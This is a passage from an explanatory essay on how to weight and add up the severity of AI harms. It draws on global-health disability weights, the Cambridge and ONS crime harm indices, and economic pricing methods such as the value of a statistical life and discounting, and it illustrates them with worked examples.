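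Two features of the scale affect any total calculated from it. One incident can cause several kinds of harm, so a sum over categories can count it more than once. The Negligible level also includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so a reader of the public scale can't tell a trivial privacy breach from no breach. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), which analyses an export of the ten-category data, has a separate value of 0 and treats it as the absence of any recorded severity.

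The tracker leaves out diffuse harms, which build up over many events. The MIT AI Risk Initiative gives labour displacement as an example. If ten thousand firms each stop hiring one junior clerk, no single event looks like an incident, so there is nothing to rate. That is a reasonable limit for a database of incidents, but a low total doesn't show that diffuse harms are small.

Mylius offers the scale only as a relative measure within each category, and does not claim that a level in one category is equivalent to the same level in another. But one of the website's preset views lists incidents caused by malicious actors "most severe first", ranking each by its highest severity score in any category. A level-4 privacy harm and a level-4 physical harm therefore tie, which makes sense only if the two levels are equivalent.

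### What goes wrong when people average severity levels

Even within one category, the levels are ordinal, so they rank harms without measuring how much worse one level is than another. An older CSET scale in the AI Incident Database is an example. "Negligible" harm is a minor inconvenience that is easily remedied. "Moderate" harm includes injuries without deaths. "Severe" harm covers the death or grave injury of a small number of people, as well as significant disruption of political interests or civil liberties across a region or country. It also includes near misses of both kinds, so harms that nearly happened share a level with harms that did. Most people would accept that severe harm is worse than moderate harm, but the definitions don't imply how many times worse it is.

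Averaging levels requires those missing step sizes. Suppose that one system caused three incidents rated 3, 3 and 3, and another caused three rated 1, 1 and 5. The average levels are

$$\frac{3+3+3}{3} = 3 \qquad \frac{1+1+5}{3} \approx 2.3$$

so the first system looks worse. Now suppose that each level is ten times as bad as the one below, which gives level 1 a value of 1, level 3 a value of 100 and level 5 a value of 10,000. The averages become

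$$\frac{100+100+100}{3} = 100 \qquad \frac{1+1+10{,}000}{3} = 3{,}334$$

and the second system looks more than thirty times as bad as the first. Both sets of numbers respect the order of the levels, so the scale itself gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

A factor much smaller than ten also reverses the result. If each level is $k$ times as bad as the one below, the second system is worse whenever $2 + k^4 > 3k^2$, which for $k > 1$ means $k > \sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. A tester who averages the raw levels assumes that a catastrophe is five times as bad as a negligible incident, even though a negligible incident on the tracker's scale may have involved no harm at all.

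Some scales have much larger steps. On a related scale that the research group MIT FutureTech gave to experts, the top level for physical harm starts at more than a million deaths. The top level for financial loss runs from $100 billion to over $10 trillion, so two events on the same level can differ by a factor of 100. Large steps also make rating errors more serious. If each level is ten times as bad as the one below, the one- or two-point differences that Mylius found mean misjudging the harm by a factor of 10 or 100.

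Researchers in many fields average ordinal ratings anyway. This is partly defensible, because the choice of step sizes doesn't matter if every plausible choice gives the same ranking. That happens when one system has at least as many incidents as the other at or above every level. The example doesn't meet this condition, because the first system has more incidents at level 3 or above, but only the second has one at level 5. Averaging can also be defended when each step on the scale represents a tenfold increase in harm, because the average then tracks the geometric mean of the harms. That mean is about 22 for the second system and 100 for the first. But a geometric mean describes something like a typical incident and greatly reduces the influence of the worst one, while a regulator usually wants to know the total damage.

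The median falls at the same severity level whatever numbers the levels are given, as long as their order is kept. It is level 3 for the first system and level 1 for the second. But the median doesn't reflect how severe the worst incident is, so the second system's would still be level 1 if its level-5 incident had killed everyone in a city.

To add severities up, somebody has to decide how far apart the levels are. For their teenage mental-health test, Yu and colleagues started from a clinical scale with levels 0, 1, 2 and 3 and, with experts' help, converted these to severities of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. The top level then counts ten times as much as level 1, instead of three times. If the experts' numbers are good, the result approximates a ratio scale, which has a true zero and on which "ten times as bad" has a meaning. *SciHazard* multiplied by its severity levels directly, so its top level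 counts five times as much as its lowest.

### How global health gets its weights

Health researchers have spent three decades on a similar problem. Blindness, depression and back pain differ in kind, and a government that counted only deaths would give none of them any weight. The Global Burden of Disease study, which began in the early 1990s, puts them on a scale with death by means of the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY. One DALY is the loss of one year of full health. For a given condition,

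$$\text{DALY} = \underbrace{D \times L}_{\text{years of life lost}} + \underbrace{I \times w \times T}_{\text{years lived with disability}}$$

where $D$ is the number of deaths, $L$ is the number of years each person who died could still have expected to live, $I$ is the number of new cases, and $T$ is how long each case lasts. The disability weight $w$ runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. (Recent rounds of the study usually multiply the number of people living with a condition in a given year by its weight, but the idea is the same.)

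If a person goes blind at 40 and dies at 70, and the study's reference table gives a 70-year-old another 18 years, the early death contributes 18 DALYs. The 2013 round set the weight for blindness at 0.187, so the 30 years of blindness contribute $0.187 \times 30 = 5.6$ DALYs, for a total of 23.6.

The figure 0.187 comes from a method that the study adopted for its 2010 round. *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (Salomon et al., 2012) describes the method. The researchers surveyed about 30,000 people, in person in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru and Tanzania, by telephone in the United States, and online. Respondents were given short descriptions of two imaginary people and said which was healthier. Each answer shows only which person the respondent considers healthier, not by how much, but the share of respondents who agree helps to estimate the difference. If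 nearly everyone chooses the same person, the two health states are probably far apart, and if respondents split evenly, the states are close. A statistical model turns these shares into distances. In a simple version, 84 percent agreement puts two states one unit apart and 98 percent puts them two units apart.

That gives the spacing between health states but doesn't place them between full health and death. To do this, some online respondents compared two health programmes, one that would save 1,000 people from a rapid death and another that would spare a larger number of people a lasting, non-fatal condition. If people consider preventing 1,000 deaths and preventing 5,000 cases of the condition equally good, the condition has a weight of about 0.2.

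So the numbers rest on far more than one author's sense of what level 4 should mean, and the step sizes come from respondents' choices, which other researchers can collect again. But the numbers are still sensitive to wording. The weight for complete hearing loss rose from 0.033 in the 2010 round to 0.215 in the 2013 round, after researchers rewrote the short description that respondents judged.

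The main dispute is about what the weights measure and who should set them. In the 1990s, the study asked panels of health professionals how many disabled people would have to gain a year of life to match a year gained by 1,000 healthy people. Arnesen and Nord (1999), in *The value of DALY life*, objected that this question presupposes that a disabled person's life is worth less. The newer surveys avoid it by asking who is healthier, and Salomon and colleagues say their weights measure lost health, not the worth of a life. Nord replied in 2013 that "healthier" is unclear, since respondents may picture symptoms, lost abilities or how miserable they would be. The surveys also draw on the general public, although many people with disabilities rate their own lives higher than outsiders expect.

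The choice of weight can change the results substantially. The 1990s weight for blindness was 0.6. With that weight, the person in the example would have lost 36 DALYs instead of 23.6, and a programme that prevents blindness would have looked three times as valuable for each year of sight it saves.

AI testers could use the same method for some harms. They could ask survey respondents who is worse off, a person whose home address has leaked or one who has lost a month's pay to a scam, and with enough answers they could estimate how far apart the two harms are in severity. The method would be harder to apply to help with a weapon, which may lead to no deaths or to a great many, and to damage to an election, which isn't a state that any one person lives in. Respondents would also be judging harms that few of them have experienced, much as sighted respondents judge blindness. Criminologists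 have mostly taken their weights from the sentences that courts hand down instead.

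## Crime harm indices and crime counts as a model for weighting AI harms

Police statistics have the same problem as the average failure rates of models A and B. In a total of recorded crimes, a murder and a stolen bicycle each count as one, so whether the total rises or falls depends largely on thefts. Sherman (2020) points out in *How to Count Crime* that the total could fall even if murders rose by 10,000 percent, as long as thefts halved.

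Criminologists have tried to weight crimes by severity since at least 1964, when Thorsten Sellin and Marvin Wolfgang published an index based on people's ratings of short crime descriptions. In a similar American survey done later, the most serious crime scored 72.1 and the least serious 0.2. *The Cambridge Crime Harm Index* (Sherman, Neyroud and Neyroud, 2016) reports that police never adopted these ratings for everyday use. It proposes instead weighting each crime by the number of days in prison that official guidelines already recommend for it.

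### How the Cambridge index turns crimes into days

In England and Wales, the Sentencing Council, a body of judges and other experts, publishes a "starting point" for most offences. This is the sentence a judge considers before taking into account the offender's record or anything that makes the case better or worse than usual. The Cambridge index multiplies it by the number of crimes:

$$H = \sum_k c_k \, d_k$$

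Here $c_k$ is the number of crimes of type $k$ and $d_k$ is the starting point in days. The starting point for murder is 15 years, so $d_k$ is $15 \times 365 = 5{,}475$. The formula is the same weighted sum as in a safety score, with counts in place of failure rates. These are some of Sherman and colleagues' figures for 2011/12, with each offence's share of the totals.

| Offence | Crimes | Days each | Total days | Share of crimes | Share of harm |
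|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homicide | 553 | 5,475 | 3,027,675 | 0.02% | 2.5% |
| Rape | 16,038 | 1,825 | 29,269,350 | 0.5% | 24.1% |
| Grievous bodily harm with intent | 17,777 | 1,460 | 25,954,420 | 0.6% | 21.4% |
| Robbery | 74,688 | 365 | 27,261,120 | 2.3% | 22.4% |
| Fraud | 181,023 | 20 | 3,620,460 | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| Shoplifting | 308,326 | 2 | 616,652 | 9.5% | 0.5% |

Police recorded 558 shopliftings for every homicide, but the homicides add about five times as many days to the harm total. Homicide is still a small share of that total. Rape, robbery and grievous bodily harm together make up 68 percent of the harm but only about 3 percent of the crimes. In a small place, homicide can make up most of the total. Sherman's 2020 statement gives the example of a village with 100 bicycle thefts, 20 burglaries and 2 murders, where the murders account for 95 percent of the 11,530 days.

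Many starting points are community orders or fines, which the index converts into days in prison. For a community order, it divides the unpaid work into eight-hour days, so the 150 hours for a basic burglary become about 19 days. For a fine, it uses the time someone on the minimum wage would need to earn the money. The £120 fine for stealing a bicycle took about 14 hours to earn at the 2020 wage, which rounds up to 2 days. This treats a day at work as equal to a day in a cell. Almost anyone would choose the day at work, so the conversion probably gives minor crimes more weight than it should.

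Maintaining even this rule has required some judgement. The minimum wage has risen while the fines have stayed the same, so a strict calculation would now give minor crimes fewer days. The Cambridge Centre for Evidence-Based Policing's *What is the Cambridge Crime Harm Index?* explains that Eleanor Neyroud, who maintains the index, considered raising the assumed fines in line with wages, but this would have put the largest fines close to community orders, which are a more serious penalty. She kept the old scores of 1, 2 and 3 days, partly to spare police forces from changing their databases.

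Sherman and colleagues also compare 2002/03 with 2011/12. The number of crimes fell by 37 percent, from 5.15 million to 3.23 million, while weighted harm fell by only 21 percent. The paper's printed harm totals omit fraud, although its crime counts include it. This slip doesn't affect the argument, because harm fell by 21.2 percent with fraud included and 20.3 percent without it.

Harm fell more slowly because many of the crimes that disappeared were minor. Thefts from vehicles dropped by 363,000, which reduced total harm by about as much as 2,000 fewer robberies would have. Recorded rapes rose by 3,100, which added 5.7 million days. Some of that rise may reflect victims reporting more or police recording more, and no choice of weights can correct for this.

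### Why the index leaves out crimes that police discover

The Cambridge index is meant to count only crimes that victims or witnesses report. It excludes drug arrests, traffic arrests and shoplifting that store detectives catch, because those numbers depend on how hard somebody was looking. A police force that moves officers to drug enforcement will record more drug crime even if dealers sell no more than before. Sherman and colleagues estimate that over 15 percent of the crimes recorded in 2012/13 were thefts and minor drug offences of this kind. (Their own worked figures still include all shoplifting.)

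A single total can also make good police work look bad. In Sherman's example, officers search more people for weapons and find more knives. This probably makes the streets safer, but it is reported as a rise in knife crime. He would put crimes that police discover in a separate index, where a higher figure counts to the police's credit. He would also have one index for crimes that companies detect and another for crimes from earlier years that victims have only now reported.

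### Three tests for a set of weights

Sherman and colleagues apply three tests to any set of weights. Weights pass the democracy test if they come from a process that an elected government adopted to settle conflicting views. Officers in Britain, Australia and Latin America had told the researchers that they could not use a harm index openly until their government approved it. Sentencing guidelines have an advantage on this test because Parliament gave the Sentencing Council the job of writing them.

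Under the reliability test, the same harm must get the same score in every place and year. Sherman and colleagues think weights based on actual court sentences would fail this test, because judges react to whatever crime is in the news. Under the cost test, anyone must be able to use the weights without new funding. The Cambridge index needs only published crime counts and a pocket calculator.

Most rival methods fail at least one of these tests. Surveys of crime victims cannot cover murder. Maximum sentences reflect the rare worst case, so stealing a milk bottle would count as heavily as the most serious theft. A method based on Pennsylvania's "offence gravity scores" comes closest to the Cambridge index, but its scores run only from 1 to 14, so 14 minor misdemeanours would count as much as one murder.

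These tests are better at predicting whether police will adopt a set of weights than at showing that the weights are right. Sherman and colleagues say that adoption is the tests' purpose. But none of them checks whether a crime with a 200-day starting point does twice as much harm as one with a 100-day starting point. Days in prison measure punishment on a ratio scale, but they measure harm on a ratio scale only if harm is proportional to punishment.

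The Sentencing Council chose a suitable punishment for each offence, but Parliament never voted on the resulting ratios, such as one murder equalling 2,738 shopliftings. The guidelines therefore give the index less democratic authority than Sherman and colleagues suggest, though more than a researcher could claim for weights they chose themselves.

### The official score and its different answers

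The Office for National Statistics (ONS), which publishes crime figures for England and Wales, wanted weights too. It rejected the guidelines because they had too many gaps to match its detailed list of offences. For its Crime Severity Score, ONS (2016) instead used the sentences that courts had passed over the previous five years. The weight of an offence is

$$w = p_c L + p_o E + p_f \frac{F}{88}$$

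where $p_c$, $p_o$ and $p_f$ are the shares of sentences that were prison terms, community orders and fines. $L$ is the average prison term in days. $E$ is the value of a community order, which ONS sets at 8, 15 or 30 days depending on how demanding it is. $F$ is the average fine in pounds, and £88 is an assumed day's earnings.

Suppose that courts send 20 percent of offenders to prison for an average of 300 days, give 50 percent the most demanding community order, which counts as 30 days, and fine 30 percent an average of £176, which counts as 2 days. The offence's weight is then $0.2 \times 300 + 0.5 \times 30 + 0.3 \times 2 = 75.6$ days. ONS multiplies each offence's weight by the number of crimes of that type, adds up the results and divides by the population.

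Some weights still depend on ONS's own choices. It gives murder a fixed 30 years, the longest term in the guidelines short of a whole-life sentence, so a murder counts for twice as many days as in the Cambridge index. Where courts had sentenced nobody for an offence, ONS used the weight of a similar one. It also warns that its weights are not meant as a pure ranking of offences by severity.

Nationally, the severity score and the plain crime rate moved in much the same way from 2003 to 2016, and ONS concluded that the score adds little at that level. Weighting can matter more locally. In Nottinghamshire, for example, the crime rate rose by 5 percent between 2013 and 2016 but the severity score rose by 30 percent, because violent and sexual offences rose while some common thefts fell.

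However, inspectors had recently found that police were failing to record about a fifth of crimes, and ONS thinks better recording since then explains much of the increase across most forces. The Police Foundation's *Perspectives on policing* (2017) warns against using the score to judge performance. It argues that the score is mainly useful for drawing attention to severe abuse crimes, and that changes in the recorded numbers of these crimes are a poor indicator of performance.

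*Comparing methods for measuring crime harm/severity* (Ashby, 2017) applied both sets of weights to the crimes that police recorded in 2015–16. Some of the resulting shares of total harm follow.

| Offence group | Cambridge index | Crime Severity Score |
|---|---|---|
| Rape | 36.3% | 20.1% |
| Violence with injury | 23.7% | 23.0% |
| Domestic burglary | 2.1% | 16.1% |
| Drug trafficking | 4.8% | 2.3% |

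A police chief would treat burglary as a minor part of the workload under the Cambridge index, but as not far behind rape under the official score. Both indices measure severity in days in prison under the same country's law, so people who agree to take weights from criminal sentences must still make other choices that greatly affect the results.

For most offences, the average sentence is longer than the starting point. Assault with injury has a starting point equal to 19 days, but the average sentence is 184 days. Ashby suggests this may be because police often deal with the mildest cases without going to court, which leaves judges with the worse ones, and because repeat offenders get longer sentences. Ashby also points to the one-third reduction for early guilty pleas, which instead lowers the average for crimes where most people plead guilty.

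Sherman considers this a serious flaw, because about 90 percent of sentences in England and Wales go to people with earlier convictions. He argues that a murder victim is just as dead whether or not the murderer is a first offender. Ashby is less convinced that the guidelines are better. For example, burglars who trick their way into a home almost always choose vulnerable victims, and average sentences reflect that but the guidelines' starting points do not. He finds no reason to prefer either index, considers both better than plain crime counts, and wants researchers and police to agree on one.

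He also calculates that if the government distributed a quarter of its police grant according to harm, switching from one index to the other would change the annual grant by more than £1 million for 33 of the 43 forces. The West Midlands has the third-highest rate of harm on the Cambridge index but the seventeenth-highest on the official score.

### How bias in sentencing can enter the weights

Weights based on past sentences can also carry unfair treatment by the courts into the score. *The risk of negative feedback loops in some weighted measures of crime harm* (Lewis et al., 2024) makes this argument about ethnic disparities in England and Wales. Studies cited in the paper found that minority ethnic suspects were more likely to be charged than white British suspects of the same age and sex, for the same type of offence. Minority ethnic defendants were also more likely to plead not guilty,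 which meant that, if convicted, they did not get the reduced sentence given for a guilty plea. In drug cases, they had more than twice the odds of going to prison.

All of this lengthens the average sentence for crimes with many minority ethnic offenders. If a third of offenders received sentences 30 percent longer than everyone else's for the same conduct, the average sentence and the weight would both be 10 percent too high. Lewis and colleagues fear a feedback loop in which a heavier weight raises the harm score of certain neighbourhoods, police send more officers there, the officers find more offences, and the resulting sentences go into the next set of weights.

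They describe the loop as a worst case and don't show that it has happened. To support their argument, they point out that the official weight for drug trafficking rose from 513 to 667 when ONS moved to newer sentencing data. That is fairly weak evidence, because drug sentences were getting longer in general, and the rise could come from judges treating everyone more harshly.

Lewis and colleagues find no evidence of the same problem in the Cambridge index. Its starting points don't depend on who the defendant is, though they could still be unfair if the Sentencing Council set them higher for crimes associated with minorities. In Ashby's figures, trafficking made up a larger share of harm on the Cambridge weights than on the official ones, so switching to guidelines could remove a bias and still give drug crime more weight overall. The Cambridge rule against counting crimes that police discover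 would probably do more to break the loop, because it removes drug arrests from the main total. Lewis and colleagues think this rule might help, but note that it would not remove bias from every stage that affects sentences.

### Where police and governments use the indices

The UK government lists ONS's *Crime Severity Score* (2025), which covers the year to March 2025, among its accredited official statistics. By contrast, no government had officially adopted the full Cambridge system as of 2020, though Sherman reported that Sweden's police were moving towards an index of their own. Researchers have published similar indices for Denmark, Western Australia, California and New Zealand. Canada has had an official index based on actual sentences since 2008.

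London's Metropolitan Police uses the Cambridge weights to list the most dangerous people suspected of violence against women and girls, and updates the list every month. According to the Cambridge Centre for Evidence-Based Policing, police had charged 126 of these suspects with 574 offences by March 2025. The Centre gives no comparison with a list ranked by number of offences, so it's hard to tell how much the weights contributed.

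An earlier study in Suffolk found that 1.77 percent of about 25,000 couples known to police for domestic violence accounted for 80 percent of the harm. That could help police decide whom to protect first. But weights that range from 1 to 5,475 days will produce a small, very harmful group in almost any set of crimes that includes a few of the most serious.

The Centre has also produced a provisional index for India, which applies English sentencing guidelines to the closest matching Indian offences. It offers the index as a proof of concept until India has one based on its own values or institutions. The Indian version passes the cost test but fails the democracy test, because no Indian legislature had any say in the English guidelines. An AI benchmark with users in fifty countries would have the same problem.

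### What happens when AI failures count in days

Nobody seems to have published a proposal to weight an AI safety score by prison sentences. The closest is *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022), which is about training AI systems, not scoring them. It suggests that a system should learn a penalty for each violation of someone's rights, with larger penalties for more serious violations. Developers could use legal penalties as training data, since these ought to reflect how severe a violation is.

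Applying the criminologists' method to a safety score is therefore speculative, but the arithmetic is simple. In the earlier example of models A and B, an insult could get 1 day, the Cambridge weight for common assault, and a leak of personal data could get 2 days, the weight for shoplifting. Help with fraud could get the 20 days for fraud, and help with a mass-casualty weapon could get the 5,475 days for one murder.

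| Category | Days per failure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 1 | 40 | 10 |
| Disclosure of personal data | 2 | 40 | 20 |
| Help with fraud | 20 | 400 | 200 |
| Help with a mass-casualty weapon | 5,475 | 0 | 54,750 |
| Total days | | 480 | 54,980 |

Model A now looks more than a hundred times as safe as B, whereas equal weights put B ahead. The ranking doesn't depend on an exact murder figure, because A stays ahead as long as a weapons answer counts for more than 25 days, the equivalent of one and a quarter frauds.

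But these starting points are for completed crimes, and a model's unsafe answers are only hazards. If one weapons answer in 1,000 led to a single death, the weight of a weapons answer would fall to about 5 days, and B would be ahead again unless the tester also discounted the other failures. The tester would need to know how often each kind of answer leads to a crime, and sentencing guidelines don't contain that information.

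A successful attack could also kill thousands of people. Crime statistics can account for this after the event by counting each victim, so 1,000 murders add 5.475 million days to the total, but a tester looking at one answer has no victims to count. The sentence for an offence such as making a chemical weapon doesn't reflect the number of possible deaths either, because the maximum is life in prison whether the weapon could kill ten people or a million.

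Other AI harms would get no weight. Most insults are not crimes. An employer whose software turns away qualified women may have to pay compensation but is unlikely to go to prison. The slow, diffuse harms that MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* leaves out, such as lost entry-level jobs, mostly involve no offence either. The gaps would be far larger for a list of AI harms than for recorded crimes, where Ashby had to leave out four of 124 categories for lack of a guideline, covering less than 0.1 percent of the crimes.

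The Cambridge team fills such gaps by using the weight of a "near" offence. Eleanor Neyroud did this for each of the offences created by the Online Safety Act 2023 that have no sentencing guidelines yet. An AI tester could do the same, as in the example, where an insult has the weight of a common assault. But the tester then has to decide which offence is near, so the weight for insults comes more from the tester's judgment of similarity than from Parliament.

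Sentences also mix harm with blame. Lewis and colleagues note that courts in England and Wales must consider both the harm an offence caused and the offender's culpability. Starting points leave out an offender's record, but they still depend on intent. A careless driver who kills a pedestrian gets a much shorter sentence than a murderer, although both victims die. Chatbots would produce many similar pairs. One might give a worried parent a made-up "safe" dose, and another might help a poisoner choose a lethal one. Weights based on sentences would treat the second failure as far worse, although a child could die in either case. That makes sense for deciding whom to punish, but it is much less clear that it makes sense for deciding which model is safer.

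### Harms that only testers find

The Cambridge rule about police discoveries has a parallel in AI testing. A developer that hires more people to attack its model will find more failures, just as a police force that carries out more searches finds more knives. Benchmarks avoid part of this problem by giving every model the same prompts and reporting a rate. Open-ended attacks and incident reports have no such control. According to TIME, the rise in AI incidents partly reflects growing media scrutiny, and journalists cover only some of them.

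Separate totals would therefore help with AI too. If a company published the failures that users report separately from those that its own testers find, it would have less reason to test half-heartedly. But the headline figure should include what testers find, unlike the Cambridge index, which leaves out crimes that police discover. A figure based only on users' complaints would contain mostly the mildest harms. Users will complain about insults and leaked data, but someone who gets usable weapons advice will not report it, so testers are almost the only people who could find that failure before an attack.

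Heavy weights also create a temptation to cheat. Sherman and colleagues acknowledge that police might misclassify rapes and murders if these dominated the total. They reply that such crimes are rare and therefore easy to audit, and that officers who expect an audit may be especially careful. This argument also applies well to AI harms. In the example, outside experts could check nearly all of B's score by reading only its ten weapons answers, whereas checking an unweighted average would mean sampling thousands of responses.

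### Other sources of weights for AI harms

Designers of AI tests have so far taken their weights from elsewhere. *SafetyAnalyst* (2024), a system that decides whether a prompt is too harmful to answer, fits its weights to labelled examples. Defamation received the highest weight, above harm to children and self-harm. Defamation is a civil matter in England, so an index based on criminal sentences would give it no weight. The fitted weights probably show which features best predict the labels, which is useful for filtering prompts but doesn't mean that defamation is worse than harm to children.

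*First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark of medical advice, counts a moderate harm as 8 mild ones and a severe harm as 24. These weights were chosen from many combinations because they kept the ranking of models stable. That resembles the reliability test, but a stable ranking is no evidence that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one. The weights are mainly a statistical convenience, although the severity levels do rest on expert judgement, since physicians rated how severe each error was.

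Yu and colleagues use the law to set the severity term in one estimate, for a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted text. They start with statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of the owner's actual loss and which average about $31,600. They multiply this by the model's failure rate, the number of relevant requests and the chance that an infringement leads to a lawsuit. The result is roughly $10,000 a year for a medium-sized platform, which they present as an order-of-magnitude illustration. Because the chance of a lawsuit is only about 0.2 percent, this figure measures what the company can expect to pay but is a poor measure of what copyright owners lose, and it would barely reflect harm to victims who cannot afford a lawyer.

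## Pricing AI harms in cost-benefit and regulatory impact analysis

When governments have to compare different kinds of harm, they usually convert them into money rather than days in prison. Money can cover harms that are mostly outside criminal law, such as a hiring tool that turns away qualified women, and it puts the harm a rule prevents in the same unit as the rule's cost. In a safety score, each failure would be weighted by its price, and the total would be in dollars. Economists estimate these prices in several ways, which can give very different figures for the same harm.

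### How a harm gets a price

The simplest method is to add up the money victims lose. If a scammer uses an email written by a chatbot to take $2,000 from a shop assistant, who then misses a day's work dealing with her bank, the market loss is $2,000 plus a day's wages. Strict cost-benefit analysts count only the wages, because the $2,000 has moved to the scammer, but most people would find that an odd way to rate a fraud. The method works poorly for a leaked home address, because it counts the bills of a victim who moves house but nothing for one who stays and sleeps badly.

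Courts assign monetary values to fear and distress, so analysts can use their awards as estimates. But awards exist only for harms that lead to lawsuits. A court may also set an award high to deter others, in which case the amount reflects punishment as well as harm.

Economists generally prefer to measure willingness to pay, the most that people would give up to avoid a harm. They infer it from behaviour, such as how much less buyers pay for a house under a flight path, or they ask in surveys. For privacy, the amount depends heavily on whether people already have it. In *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013), Acquisti, John and Loewenstein gave shoppers one of two gift cards and let them switch to the other. One was worth $10 and kept purchases anonymous, while the other was worth $12 and linked purchases to the shopper's name. About half of the shoppers who started with the anonymous card kept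 it, but only about a tenth of those who started with the $12 card gave up $2 to become anonymous. An analyst who prices leaks must therefore decide whether people already own their privacy or have to buy it, which is more a legal and moral question than an economic one.

For deaths, the standard figure is the value of a statistical life (VSL). Suppose that 100,000 people each face a 1-in-100,000 risk of death and each would pay $100 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average this would prevent one death:

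$$\text{VSL} = \frac{\text{amount each person pays}}{\text{reduction in each person's risk}} = \frac{\$100}{1/100{,}000} = \$10\text{ million}$$

The value of a statistical life describes how people trade small risks of death against money, not the price anyone would put on their own certain death. Economists often estimate it from wages. If a job with an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death each year pays $1,000 a year more than a similar safe job, the workers' choices imply a value of $10 million.

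In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) applies a value of about $10 million per life to the risk of an AI catastrophe. At that value, each person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk of death, which is more than a year's economic output per person. Spread over 20 years, this comes to $5,000 a year, roughly the 5 percent of GDP that Jones thinks society could justify spending annually, depending on how effective the spending is.

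The weak point is the extrapolation from small risks to large ones. People who would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk would, at the same rate, pay $5 million to remove a 1-in-2 risk, but hardly any of them have that much money. Jones also builds a formal model, which in most of the cases he considers justifies spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year, even with no weight on the welfare of future generations.

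### Discounting and income

Analysts usually count a future loss as smaller than an equal loss today, because money set aside now would grow in the meantime. A loss of $X$ dollars in $t$ years has a present value of $X/(1+r)^t$, where $r$ is the discount rate. The rates that governments use give these present values for a $1 trillion loss.

| Discount rate | Where it comes from | Loss in 20 years | Loss in 50 years |
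|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | US guidance of 2023 | $673 billion | $372 billion |
| 3% | US guidance of 2003 | $554 billion | $228 billion |
| 3.5% | UK guidance | $503 billion | $179 billion |
| 7% | US guidance of 2003 | $258 billion | $34 billion |

In the United States, the discount rate changes with the party in power. Circular A-4 is the White House budget office's guidance to federal agencies on analysing major rules. Under the 2003 version, agencies should report results at both 3 and 7 percent. In November 2023, the Biden administration revised the circular and lowered the main rate to 2 percent. A loss 50 years away counts eleven times as much at that rate as at 7 percent. In January 2025, President Trump directed the office, in Executive Order 14192, to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 version.

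The discount rate matters much less for AI harms that might arrive soon. If the trillion-dollar loss is five years away, its present value at 2 percent is only about a quarter higher than at 7 percent.

Discounting money is easier to defend than discounting lives. At an annual discount rate of 7 percent, 29 deaths in 50 years count about as much as one death today, although each of the 29 people would lose as much as someone who dies today. Supporters of discounting lives reply that money invested now could save more lives later, so a planner who discounts money but not lives would always have a reason to postpone spending on safety.

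Willingness to pay also depends on ability to pay. To transfer a VSL from a rich country to a poor one, economists commonly use

$$\text{VSL}_{\text{poor}} = \text{VSL}_{\text{rich}} \times \left(\frac{Y_{\text{poor}}}{Y_{\text{rich}}}\right)^{\varepsilon}$$

where $Y$ is average income and $\varepsilon$ is how strongly the value rises with income. If $\varepsilon$ is 1, a country with a tenth of the income gets a tenth of the value, $1 million instead of $10 million. A faulty medical chatbot that killed five people there would count for half as much as one that killed a single person in the rich country. When economists writing for the IPCC's 1995 report valued deaths in poor countries at a small fraction of deaths in rich ones, several governments protested.

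Within one country, agencies usually avoid this problem by using a single average value for everybody. The 2023 version of Circular A-4 allowed agencies to give more weight to money that poorer people gain or lose. Its suggested formula counted a dollar lost by someone on half the median income as about $2.60. The 2003 text contains no such formula, so the executive order removed this option along with the 2 percent rate.

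### From a failure rate to an annual bill

The copyright estimate by Yu and colleagues, about $10,000 a year in liability for a medium-sized platform, is the product of five figures.

| Factor | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak attempts that succeed on copyright | 0.6% | HarmBench, a benchmark, for GPT-4 Turbo |
| User queries that are jailbreak attempts | 0.95% | The WildChat conversations |
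| Lawsuits per takedown notice | 0.2% | 3,944 US lawsuits and about 2 million notices a year |
| Queries a year | 3.65 million | 1,000 daily users with 10 queries each |
| Typical award | $31,591 | 202 US awards from 2011 to 2020 |

The product of the factors is about $12,900. Yu and colleagues get $10,000 because they round the factors to powers of ten. They acknowledge that the second factor could be too high, since many jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) have nothing to do with copyright, or too low, since users can ask for a paywalled article without a jailbreak.

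The award figure is probably too low. Yu and colleagues used the geometric mean of the awards, which gives little weight to the few huge ones, but the expected cost of a lawsuit depends on the arithmetic mean. By their figures, most awards lie between about $345 and $2.9 million. If the logarithms of the awards are normally distributed, the arithmetic mean is about $400,000 and the annual cost exceeds $160,000.

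The estimate also becomes implausible for larger platforms. The four factors other than the award imply 0.41 lawsuits a year for 1,000 daily users, so a chatbot with 100 million daily users would face about 41,000 a year. That is ten times the number of copyright lawsuits filed in the United States each year. The third factor is probably the cause. It measures lawsuits per takedown notice, but most passages that a chatbot copies in private conversations never lead to a notice, so the chance that a copied passage leads to a lawsuit must be far below 0.2 percent.

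Yu and colleagues invite others to use their own figures, and their method makes each assumption easy to find and challenge. But a tester pricing an AI's help with a weapon would have no lawsuits, notices or awards to start from.

### What official assessments have priced

Government analysts also struggle to price AI harms, and they have mostly left those harms out of their totals. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023) accompanied a white paper on regulating AI. The department wanted to address risks including damage to physical and mental health, discrimination and loss of privacy. It compared three policies with doing nothing over ten years, in millions of pounds at 2019 prices.

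| | Option 1: principles without legal force | Option 2: regulators must consider the principles | Option 3: new regulator and binding requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priced costs | 203.4 | 387.0 | 7,566.7 |
| Priced benefits | 35.9 | 35.9 | 56.7 |
| Net present social value | −167.6 | −351.1 | −7,510.1 |
| Reduced harm to consumers | No price | No price, but larger than option 1 | No price, but "high" |

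The department preferred option 2, whose net value of minus £351.1 million leaves out the injuries, leaks and discrimination that the policy might prevent. The department priced only one benefit, the extra demand for AI products that it expected if the public came to trust AI more, and that benefit goes to businesses. It listed reduced harm to consumers, better-informed choices, clearer rules for firms and the growth of new markets, but did not price them.

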